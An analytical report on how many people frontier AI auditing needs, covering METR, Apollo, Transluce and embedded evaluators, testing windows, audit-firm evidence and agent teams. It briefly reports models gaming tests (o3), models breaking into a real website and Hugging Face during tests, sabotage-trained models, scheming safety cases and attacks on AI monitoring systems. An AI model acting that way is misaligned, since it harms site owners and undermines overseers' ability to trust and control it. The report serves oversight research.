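An experiment with 28 experienced testers would be hard to staff because the outside organisations that check frontier AI are small. Gyges (2026) reports in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models and reviews developers' safety claims, tells the press it has about 35 employees. Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because such a small staff cannot keep track of a company with thousands of employees.

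### People and hours outside the companies

Only a handful of other organisations do similar work. Apollo Research looks for models that scheme against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit, studies how models behave and builds tools for analysing transcripts. Irregular, a security company, tests whether models can hack, and Goodfire examines what happens inside them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, agrees that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely.

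An organisation's size is a poor guide to how many of its people are checking a particular AI company. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, is a consulting firm with hundreds of thousands of staff, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with AI safety. A better measure is the number of people assigned to each evaluation and the weeks they spent on it.

In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

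A larger METR team studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The study took about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest team with a published size and end date, six people whom Apollo will send to OpenAI for four months.

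| Job | People | Length | Approximate hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR: attack on Anthropic's monitoring | 1 | 3 weeks | 120 |
| METR and Redwood Research: attack on OpenAI's monitoring | 2 | 3 weeks | 240 |
| METR: AI's effect on Anthropic's research | 2.5 (full-time equivalent) | 11 weeks | 1,100 |
| Apollo Research: pilot at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | up to 4,200 |

The hour counts assume 40-hour weeks and, for Apollo Research, that all six people work on nothing else. Together the four jobs take at most 5,700 hours, less than the roughly 6,500 spent on one year's audit of the median US listed company. This comparison does not show how many hours an audit of an AI company would need, and there are other outside checks. But each of the four jobs covers only part of what a frontier AI audit would examine.

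METR's list of its work between March and early November 2026 also includes four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and two pre-release model evaluations, one for Anthropic and one for OpenAI. With the two attacks on monitoring systems, that makes eight pieces of work, six of which concern Anthropic. METR's staff should know that company well, but they have had less chance to learn how the others work. Some of the work also overlapped, as when METR published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, in the middle of the eleven-week study of Anthropic's research.

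METR's size may be limited less by money than by the difficulty of finding qualified people, or of getting developers to give them enough access to make hiring them worthwhile. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. If each employee costs $500,000 a year including computing power (a figure made up for illustration), that would pay for the present staff for about four years.

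### Government institutes and in-house teams

Government bodies have more people. The UK AI Security Institute reported having more than 100 technical staff in 2025, about three times METR's whole workforce. The European Commission planned about 140 posts for its AI Office when it set the office up in 2024. Both figures cover more than testers, because the UK institute also does basic research and the AI Office has to enforce a law.

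Leadership at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has been changing. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that Chris Fall would be CAISI's new director. If AI testing is like accounting, a change of leadership does little harm as long as the people who run the tests stay.

Developers often name the same few organisations as outside testers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). A developer that lists five testers may have fewer than five available in a busy week, because some are also testing for its competitors.

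In-house teams do most of the checking. The Frontier Model Forum describes a process in which a company's own staff first assess whether a model has dangerous abilities and then whether the safeguards are good enough. It is hard to tell how many people do this work because "safety staff" can include people who train a model to refuse dangerous requests, people who protect it from theft, and people who test whether the first two groups succeeded. Only the third group does assurance work, though a company could reasonably count all three as safety staff.

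Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that the company had once had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and that 16 remained. Such figures are rare, but this one is a single former employee's estimate, covers only part of OpenAI's safety work, and is more than two years old.

### Pay, recruitment and departures

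AI companies can usually pay more than the organizations that examine them. In 2025 the UK institute advertised senior technical posts at up to £145,000 a year, while Anthropic advertised many research posts at more than $300,000, excluding shares. Some people will accept the lower salary because they prefer to work in the public sector or for a nonprofit.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on cooling-off periods and conflicts of interest for the outsiders who work inside the company. Such rules should make evaluators less tempted to go easy on a future employer. They could also make evaluators even harder to recruit, because a young researcher may not want a job that rules out the best-paid employers for a year afterwards.

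In-house teams lose people too. OpenAI broke up two safety teams in 2024. In May it dissolved the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, after both of the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had been given lower priority than products. He then joined Anthropic. In October OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team when Miles Brundage left. Brundage later became the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

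Those closures are well documented, but it is less clear how much safety work they stopped, because some members moved to other teams at OpenAI.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a more recent, unconfirmed report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down. If a developer bought an evaluator, the field would lose a whole team of outside evaluators at once.

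### Days or weeks to test a model

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Evaluators often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap.

In 2025 METR said it had been given little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR had noticed o3 manipulating tests in its own favour, and expected the model to score higher with more work to draw out its abilities. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

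Suppose a connection allows 500 test runs a day and five evaluators share it equally, so each gets 500 runs in five working days. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, an evaluator has a 39 percent chance of seeing it in that time. Over three weeks, the chance rises to 78 percent. If one evaluator had the whole connection for five days, the chance would be 92 percent. Hiring more testers would not change these figures, though it would help the evaluator read the transcripts more carefully. Larger teams are therefore of limited use unless developers also raise the daily limit.

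Other jobs in 2026 allowed much more time. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent four weeks assessing the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The attacks on monitoring systems lasted three weeks each, and the study of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks.

These figures do not contradict Axios, because the testers who complained about having only days had to finish before a launch, and none of these jobs had that deadline. Axios does not say how many testers complained or which developers they meant, so it is hard to tell how common such short deadlines are.

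Reviewers without a launch deadline have more time, but their results can arrive late. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. By then it had published its evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A careful review published two or three months after a risk report can still improve the next report, but it cannot affect the decision to release the model described in the first.

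Testing is also getting more expensive. Larger tests use more computing power, and some need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, not including the cost of running the test. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

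Building tests also takes skilled people's time, and mistakes can do harm. OpenAI has described hacking tests in which its models had internet access by mistake because someone had set up the environment wrongly. In one case, the invented target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one. Irregular investigated and found that the model had also used login details it came across to operate the site. It is unclear whether haste contributed to this error, but an extra day spent checking the connection and the name might have prevented it.

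Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training instead of just before release, because a misaligned model can do harm long before customers get it. The week before the Axios article, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Earlier testing would also let evaluators spread their work over months, if developers let them see unfinished models.

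### Six METR employees at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" to the company. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and understand how tests can mislead, for instance when a model pretends to share its developer's aims.

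Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions. It did so for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping competitors. METR published a list of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

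The arrangement's main advantage for staffing is that assessors have time to get to know the company, which seems to improve audits in accounting. If the company moves a launch up by a week, an assessor already has an account, a working test environment and some idea of what worried her last time.

Six people are still a small team for a company with thousands of employees, but if all six work at Anthropic full time, METR has committed 17 percent of its staff to one developer. Some of the remaining staff must do administration, research and the work for OpenAI. METR would struggle to put teams of the same size into two more companies without recruiting, and new recruits would lack the experience that made METR a sensible choice.

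Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave. METR is more like the examiners in the Little Rock case, who could inspect the thrifts' books but not demand changes.

METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. It takes no payment from Anthropic but uses its models for free. Gyges considers this a serious conflict of interest. The field is so small that a tester who refused to work with anyone she knew socially would have few colleagues, but a friendship could make it harder to keep questioning an explanation that sounds wrong.

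Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter, along with access. Her company is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access for outside evaluators. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but he thinks all four organisations are good choices and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

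Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model learns from rewards) for bad behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

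This division of labour gives each question to specialists and spreads the work across several organisations. But to catch problems that fall between the four assignments, the assessors would need permission to talk to each other, or a lead auditor who reads everything.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for its own staff in unusual detail:

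- The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, so it runs through the Christmas and New Year holidays.

- OpenAI must approve the individuals Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

- Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

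- Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks.

- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI has good reasons to screen people who will see its secrets. However, its power to approve staff also lets it keep out an awkward but capable tester, and outsiders would probably never hear about it. Publishing the number of people OpenAI has turned down, with the general reasons, would help.

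Six weeks is short for an assessor who has to learn a company's systems from scratch. If the assessor spends the first two weeks finding the right data and loses another to holidays, only half the time is left for testing. Transluce describes the pilot as a first step and plans to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment, although the details are not final. It would probably learn more on the second visit if it sent the same people.

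Apollo Research's six people have almost three times as long. They can publicly describe the limits of their work, and OpenAI may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. But they can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

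This rule affects the kind of evidence an experienced assessor is best at finding. For example, an engineer might mention over lunch that nobody has read a monitoring system's alerts since August. The assessor knows to ask about it, but she can publish it only if the company confirms it or records show that nobody opened the alerts. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, and it may lead assessors to collect better evidence. It also means assessors need time to follow up on such remarks, which a six-week visit may not allow.

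Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance, and in January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest. The second level requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine a broader range of the company's risks. Embedded assessors bring the field closer to meeting the first two requirements. However, Transluce says its access is still not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's programme focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use rather than on the company as a whole.

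### The White House deadline

Anthropic and OpenAI also signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates for carrying it out. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December.

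The accord is not binding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and Faisal adds that missing the date carries no penalty. Embarrassment may still motivate companies, because anyone can check in January which of them have named an auditor.

The deadline makes sure that somebody has the job, which is useful at any company that has no outside auditor yet. An internal team with a clear assignment also gives outsiders someone to question. But a company can announce an auditor without saying how many people the auditor will send, how experienced they are or how many weeks they will have, so it could meet the deadline with one part-time consultant.

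According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies have four weeks to hire auditors, but the standards for their internal controls are not due until January. The first auditors may therefore sign a contract with a set budget and number of hours before anyone has decided what they will audit against. An auditor in that position should probably insist on the right to renegotiate the hours in February.

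Six companies will also be looking for auditors at the same time. The deadline may change little for OpenAI and Anthropic, since both link their existing arrangements with evaluators to the accord. If the other four each wanted a team of six, they would need 24 people, more than two-thirds of METR's staff. Large consulting firms could supply that many people quickly, but most of them would have to learn on the job how AI evaluations go wrong.

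Internal teams will need people with the same skills as outside evaluators, and those people may be easiest to hire from the evaluators themselves. A company could then staff its required internal team by hiring the people it needed for the required outside evaluation.

### Voluntary access

The companies present outside assessment as an addition to their own work. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessment can complement internal safety processes but does not replace them, because internal teams know their own systems better. OpenAI likewise describes independent evaluations as a supplement to its own. This view is reasonable up to a point, since six outside assessors could not take over the testing at a company with thousands of employees, and a developer that relied on outsiders to find every flaw would probably find fewer of them.

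The Forum lists three uses for outsiders. They can confirm that the company did its tests properly, test the model with their own methods, or lend the company expertise and extra staff when it is busy. The third use adds to the developer's own capacity but isn't oversight. If an outside biologist designs a test for a developer, someone else still has to check whether the test is good. A developer could therefore work with many outside specialists and still have very few people checking its claims.

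The Forum also says that assessors more often repeat a selection of important tests than all of them, focusing on surprising results and scores close to a danger threshold. This is a sensible use of scarce staff, but it misses cases where the developer's own test was too weak to produce a surprising result. Only outsiders with time to design their own tests are likely to find these cases.

Evaluators agree that internal work is necessary, but they object to the company deciding how much outside work is done. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." He thinks this causes the short testing windows, limited access and expensive tests. An evaluator who needs three weeks but is offered four days can accept and hope for more time with the next model, or refuse, in which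 case the developer may launch the model without that evaluator's test.

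## Replacing auditors' hours with AI tools

An evaluator that gets four days with a model instead of three weeks could get more done by using AI agents, which can run tests overnight and read transcripts faster than any human tester. How much this relieves a staff shortage depends on whose work the agents replace. Software can more easily make up for a lack of people to read transcripts than for a lack of people who can judge what the transcripts mean.

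### Early evidence from audit firms

Accounting firms began investing in AI around 2010. *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues, 2022) counted the AI specialists at 36 large US audit firms between 2010 and 2019, using more than 310,000 résumés. AI in those years was mostly machine learning that picked out unusual transactions or extracted terms from contracts.

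Clients of audit firms that hired more AI specialists restated their accounts less often. When a firm's share of AI staff grew by one standard deviation more over three years, its clients were about 5 percentage points less likely to issue a restatement, against an average likelihood of 14 percent. The researchers found no link between AI hiring and accruals.

One standard deviation here is only seven extra specialists per 10,000 staff. Such a small number could still matter, because firms build their tools centrally and send them to every office. But the Big Four carried out 80 percent of the audits in the main comparison, so if one or two of those firms improved for some other reason, the improvement could look like an effect of AI.

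With the same increase in AI specialists, growth in junior accounting staff over the next four years was 11.8 percentage points lower, while middle and senior ranks showed no significant change. This estimate rests on only 117 observations, each covering one firm in one year. It describes slower growth rather than cuts. The study reports that the firms' accounting staff rose from about 54,000 to 99,000 over the decade.

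Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, reached the opposite conclusion about jobs for nearly the same years. They compared 648 audit offices before and after each hired its first AI specialist, using offices without one as a control. Offices that hired a specialist ended up with 4.3 percent more auditors, mainly junior and mid-level ones. Law and Shen also reran the earlier analysis and found that the job losses were sensitive to how it controlled for firm size.

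Law and Shen's result has a weakness too, because a growing office is more likely to hire both auditors and AI specialists. They tried to correct for this by using the local supply of AI talent as an instrument, but cities with plenty of AI talent may also have many growing companies that need audits. The two studies agree more on quality, since Law and Shen also found fewer serious restatements where offices had AI staff.

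If AI saves time, firms may give each auditor more clients. One partner told Fedyk and colleagues that firms expected an average auditor to handle up to ten clients, compared with three a decade earlier. Junior auditors with too many clients do worse work, so the extra clients could offset some of the benefit of the tools.

### Junior hiring since 2025

Newer tools can do much more of a junior's job, but the recent evidence on hiring comes mostly from news reports and executives' statements. Accountancy Age's *The Big Four's new favourite grad is AI* (2025) reported that graduate job listings in accountancy fell 44 percent in a year. It also described firms moving work to India, Malaysia and the Philippines, which would reduce graduate hiring at home even without AI.

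In *AI Is Taking Over Audit Functions* (Bloomberg Government, April 2026), the recruiter James O'Dowd wrote that firms were halting graduate hiring. He quoted KPMG's audit technology chief, Thomas Mackenzie, who expects "next to no human beings" to do routine audit testing at the firm within two to three years. O'Dowd thinks AI will replace the most junior auditors, change what senior managers do and make the best partners more productive. Senior auditors' jobs are not completely safe either, since KPMG was also cutting about 10 percent of its US audit partners.

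According to *Why we still need junior accountants in the age of AI* (2026), published by the British accounting institute ICAEW, each of the Big Four planned to hire at least 1,000 junior people in 2026, after reports of cuts in the previous two years.

Hiring trends differ even within PwC. Its US chief executive says the firm is hiring fewer junior accountants and consultants and more data scientists, as Stan (2026) reports in *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*. PwC's British firm recruited about 1,300 entry-level staff, roughly as many as the year before. Its chief executive, Marco Amitrano, blames the economy for the flat hiring and expects numbers to rise again, according to Harris-Davison (2026) in *PwC chief*.

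None of these figures separates the effect of AI from those of offshoring and a weak economy. But firms seem to agree that the junior job is changing. Ward-Brennan (2026) found in *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* that all of the Big Four have recently overhauled their UK graduate training or are now overhauling it.

### How juniors become managers

Middle managers seem to matter more to audit quality than partners do, and most of them learned the job as juniors. O'Dowd argues that auditors develop judgment by seeing hundreds of small misstatements before they have to assess a large one. If software does the testing, auditors may not get the experience they need to review its work.

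Jess Larsen, who advises organisations on AI, told ICAEW that some firms stopped taking apprentices after the 2008 financial crisis and struggled to find managers about five years later. Abramova and colleagues' figures on US audit firms imply that about 31 of every 100 recruits remain after six years. A firm that cut its intake from 100 to 70 would have about 22 left, unless more stayed. Ward-Brennan reports that graduates are moving on more slowly after their training, so more may stay for now.

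The PCAOB had already heard similar worries about remote work and offshoring. For *Insights on Culture and Audit Quality* (2024), PCAOB staff interviewed 15 practice leaders and 141 engagement partners at the six largest US audit firms. People at all six raised problems with resources. At one firm, the leaders thought they had the right people in the right places, but about 41 percent of the other partners interviewed there had concerns about competence or the number of people available.

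Most interviewees said that auditors best learn professional scepticism by watching colleagues on real engagements. Many thought that working from home had weakened this apprenticeship and left juniors less prepared. Some partners said their own work-life balance had got worse as their staff's improved, which may mean that work was shifting from staff to partners.

Auditors also lose practice to shared service centres, which do standard audit work remotely. One firm wanted its US teams to give these centres about 20 percent of all audit hours. Another increased its use of them by about 28 percent in 2023, to 84,000 hours, or 6 percent of the time it spent auditing listed companies and brokers. "Our staff now will never see cash testing, as it is done offshore," one person told the PCAOB, predicting that the effects would show when those staff became managers. People at three firms also saw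 a benefit, because the centres do routine work more consistently.

These are opinions that partners gave to the body that inspects them while inspection findings were rising, and a shortage of staff is more comfortable for partners to blame than poor leadership. The interviews also took place before most firms could have seen what happens when people who never did the basic testing become managers.

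AI may train juniors faster. Suppose a junior used to check 3,000 documents a year, of which 60 contained an error. If software now flags 300 suspicious documents for her, including 50 of those with errors, she sees nearly as many errors in a tenth of the time. But she no longer sees the 2,700 other documents, which include the ten errors the software missed and many ordinary documents that would teach her what normal looks like. She also gets less practice at noticing something odd without being prompted.

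AI evaluators face the same problem on a smaller scale. They cannot easily hire trained managers from elsewhere, because few other organizations train them. The Big Four might become a source, since Accountancy Age reports that they are developing AI assurance services, but they are also reducing the work their juniors do by hand.

### What agents can do in an AI audit

Agents can already do much of the fieldwork in an AI audit, as one did in Anthropic's test with models trained to sabotage its work. The table divides up the audit of the hypothetical coding agent that may misuse passwords.

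| Step | Work for agents | Work for people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | Suggest tests based on earlier audits | Decide what to cover and negotiate access |
| Gathering evidence | Write and run thousands of tests | Check that the tests resemble real use, and interview engineers |
| Analysis | Read every transcript and pick out suspicious ones | Judge which of them matter |
| Review | Compare each conclusion with the evidence | Read some raw transcripts and take responsibility |
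| Reporting | Draft the findings | Resist pressure to soften them |

The work in the right-hand column needs people partly because agents make mistakes and partly because someone has to be accountable for the result. A developer that dislikes a finding can dismiss it as a model's error until a person with some standing has checked it and is willing to defend it.

An agent may still help a junior tester confront the developer. Bennett and Hatfield found that juniors question senior people more readily by email than in person. An agent could send the developer every routine question in writing and keep asking until it got an answer. The tester would still have to handle the difficult conversation when an answer makes no sense.

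Using agents adds the job of reviewing their work, because an agent's summary can leave out important evidence, as it did in the sabotage test. Requiring an exact quotation for every finding can make the review quicker. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), for example, one model read other models' transcripts and could record a behaviour only if it quoted the evidence. A reviewer can check a quotation in a minute or two, but quotations don't reveal what the agent overlooked.

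### Agents that leave problems to each other

An evaluator with thousands of transcripts to review will probably divide them among several AI agents. People in groups often fail to act on a problem because each assumes somebody else will, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in teams of AI agents.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The two goals conflicted by design, because treating even the 27 patients needed to reach 95 percent would cost an average of $1,445. The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of nine copies of the same model, made up of one manager and eight programmers. They ran each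 arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

The teams' programs usually missed more cases than the single agent's. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower. With two less capable models, it was 1 to 5 points lower. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to focus on safety.

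A model then read the transcripts to check whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. The first column of figures shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, across all five models. The second shows how much of the gain remained after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours.

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Gain left |
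| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both | 32 points | 12 points |

One of the eight programmers was the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change anyone's work. Most of the benefit of having a safety lead came with more testing and more problems noticed and fixed, which fits the idea that nobody in the ordinary team thought the whole program was their job. The written specification seems instead to have made each agent's decisions more cautious.

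The second task was building a news recommender. The gaps were smaller there, and diffusion of responsibility clearly explained part of the gap for only one model. Teams with both a lead and a specification again did best overall. The third task was writing consulting proposals. Only one model showed a clear gap, and an independent ethics lead more than closed it.

These results may not apply to auditing, because the agents were building things and all of them were Claude models. The model that read the transcripts also knew how each run had turned out, which could have influenced what it recorded. A higher score on safety alone does not mean better judgment, since a program can catch every case of sepsis by treating everyone, just as an auditor can catch every flaw by flagging every transcript.

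Still, the failure closely resembles one that can occur when several subcontractors audit an AI company and nobody reads their reports together. An evaluator that uses several agents should probably assign one to check how their findings fit together and let it reopen the others' work. This takes little extra work, but a person still has to check that agent.

### When a model checks a related model

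A lead agent offers less protection if it is a copy of the agents it supervises. Models from one developer may share training data and methods, so they may miss the same problems. The lead agent's review may then add little, as when one auditor runs two overlapping tests.

The risk is greater when the auditing model and the model under audit belong to the same family. If training has led a developer's models to treat some bad behaviour as normal, one of them may not flag that behaviour when auditing another's transcripts. Srinivasan and colleagues used one Claude model to annotate transcripts from other Claude models, so their study has this weakness.

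On the sabotaged research projects, a second report from the same model, Claude Fable 5.1, added slightly more than a human's report did. But those flaws were planted in research projects, and a model may be worse at spotting a fault that it shares. An evaluator could use models from at least two developers and give them the same planted problems to see whether they miss the same ones.

### More tests per person

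In the optimistic case, agents let each person check far more material. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a problem. A tester who reads ten an hour for 65 hours gets through 650 and, if she recognises 80 percent of the problems in them, finds about five. If an agent reads all 10,000 and flags 80 of the real problems along with 5 percent of the harmless transcripts, she has 575 to review. She finishes in about 58 hours and finds 64 problems. A reviewer who recognised only 40 percent would still find 32.

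Sceptics can reply that this works only until the reviewer runs out of time. With 100,000 transcripts, the agent would flag 5,750, but in 65 hours she could still review only 650. She would find about 72 problems, only eight more than with a tenth as many transcripts. Cutting the agent's false alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent would raise the total to about 232.

Running more tests also doesn't fix a badly built test environment. To spot the fault, a person has to know what a normal run looks like, and fewer people will know that if agents do all the reading.

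On these numbers, the optimists are right about problems that an agent can recognise and a person can quickly confirm, but the sceptics have the better argument about unfamiliar problems and badly designed tests, which most need experienced people. AI tools therefore seem likely to relieve the shortage of junior auditors' time first, and could worsen the shortage of good reviewers.

An evaluator can use some of the hours it saves to train those reviewers. In the example with 10,000 transcripts, the agent left 9,425 unflagged, 20 of which contained a problem. If junior testers read 500 of these at random, which would take 50 hours, they would have only about a two-in-three chance of seeing even one of the 20. Random reading is therefore a slow way to find problems, but a manager could make it more useful by adding some transcripts with known problems and having the juniors write down their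 own verdicts before they see the agent's. This would teach the juniors what ordinary transcripts look like and show the manager which juniors could take over the reviewing.

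## How many people frontier AI auditing would need

It takes years to train a good reviewer, so the field has to start hiring well before it needs the people. Any estimate of how many relies heavily on guesses, but a simple formula shows which guesses matter most:

*N = D ÷ [h × u × (1 − qL)]*

N is the number of staff and D is the number of audit hours needed in a year. Each person works h hours a year and spends a share u of them on audits and the rest on research, training and administration. The part in round brackets allows for turnover. A share q of the staff leaves each year, and the team loses L years of output for each replacement, counting the vacancy, the newcomer's slow start and the time colleagues spend teaching.

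Frontier AI auditing would need about 167 people under the following assumptions. Eight developers each make six major releases a year, and outside testers spend 2,000 hours on each release, for a total of 96,000 hours. Each developer also gets a 10,000-hour audit of the whole company once a year, which adds 80,000 hours and brings the total to 176,000. Each person works 1,800 hours a year and spends 65 percent of them on audits, or 1,170 hours. Each year 20 percent of staff leave, and half a year's output is lost for each replacement, which lowers the average to 1,053 audit hours per person.

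| Change to the example | People needed |
| --- | --- |
| AI agents halve the hours per release | 122 |
| None | 167 |
| Turnover is 40 percent | 188 |
| Developers make twice as many releases | 258 |
| Staff spend 40 percent of their time on audits | 272 |

Doubling turnover adds only 21 people because the formula is based on hours and does not account for what people know. A tester who knows where a developer keeps its second set of logs counts the same as a newcomer who has just finished training.

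Staff may spend less than the assumed 65 percent of their time on audits. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes Beth Barnes of METR as saying that independent organisations and the companies' own safety teams feel "woefully under-resourced". They struggle to build benchmarks fast enough, respond to developers' safety claims, develop the science of assessing risk and run all the evaluations that companies and governments request. The formula counts only part of that work as audit hours.

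### Are 2,000 hours per release realistic?

Published hours for outside jobs at AI companies range from about 120 to 4,200 per job, so 2,000 hours is at least plausible. But none of those jobs covered everything an auditor would want to check about a release.

One published review shows roughly how long a small part of the work takes. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it lacked the stealth and awareness of its situation needed to do so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) examined that argument. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly 620 hours in total.

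They found serious gaps. For example, DeepMind assumed that severe harm would require the stealth of a top human expert, but in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without any stealth.

The reviewers worked from published documents and had little contact with DeepMind. DeepMind's safety framework covers three categories of risk. Reviewing one such argument for each would take almost 1,900 hours, which is nearly the whole budget for a release and doesn't include testing the model. A second review should go faster, though, because the team spent some of its time learning the method.

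### The Samsung audit

The 10,000 hours for each company audit are also a guess. The median audit of a US listed company takes roughly 6,500 hours, but auditing a frontier AI company may be more like auditing one of the largest listed companies. Heo and colleagues report that PwC used 110 auditors and 43,411 hours to audit Samsung Electronics in 2014. In the example, each AI developer gets about half as many hours, 22,000 a year. If all eight got as many as Samsung, the field would need about 330 people.

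The 110 auditors spent an average of 395 hours each on Samsung, less than a quarter of a working year. The headcount is adjusted for part-time work, so more people probably took part. PwC could assign so many people to one audit because they worked for its other clients the rest of the year. An evaluator with two or three clients cannot hire 110 people for one big audit, because it would not have enough work for them afterward.

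### What experts expected in 2024

For *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues asked 11 experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how many people it would take to audit one advanced model or major update. The experts thought that simple benchmark tests needed one to three people for a week. They expected that within one to three years, if the risks were high, four other kinds of testing would each need 10 to 100 people for a month: attacks on the model by specialists, attempts to draw out hidden abilities and tendencies, studies of how people interact with the model, and studies of its effects on society.

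These four kinds of testing would take between 40 and 400 person-months per release in total, or 6,000 to 60,000 hours. Using those figures instead of 2,000 hours raises the number of people needed to between 350 and 2,800. Adding up the lowest answers and the highest answers exaggerates the range a little, but the experts clearly disagreed or were very unsure. The period they were asked about has now arrived, and the outside jobs whose sizes have been published are still smaller than even the experts' low estimate.

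### How many people governments would need

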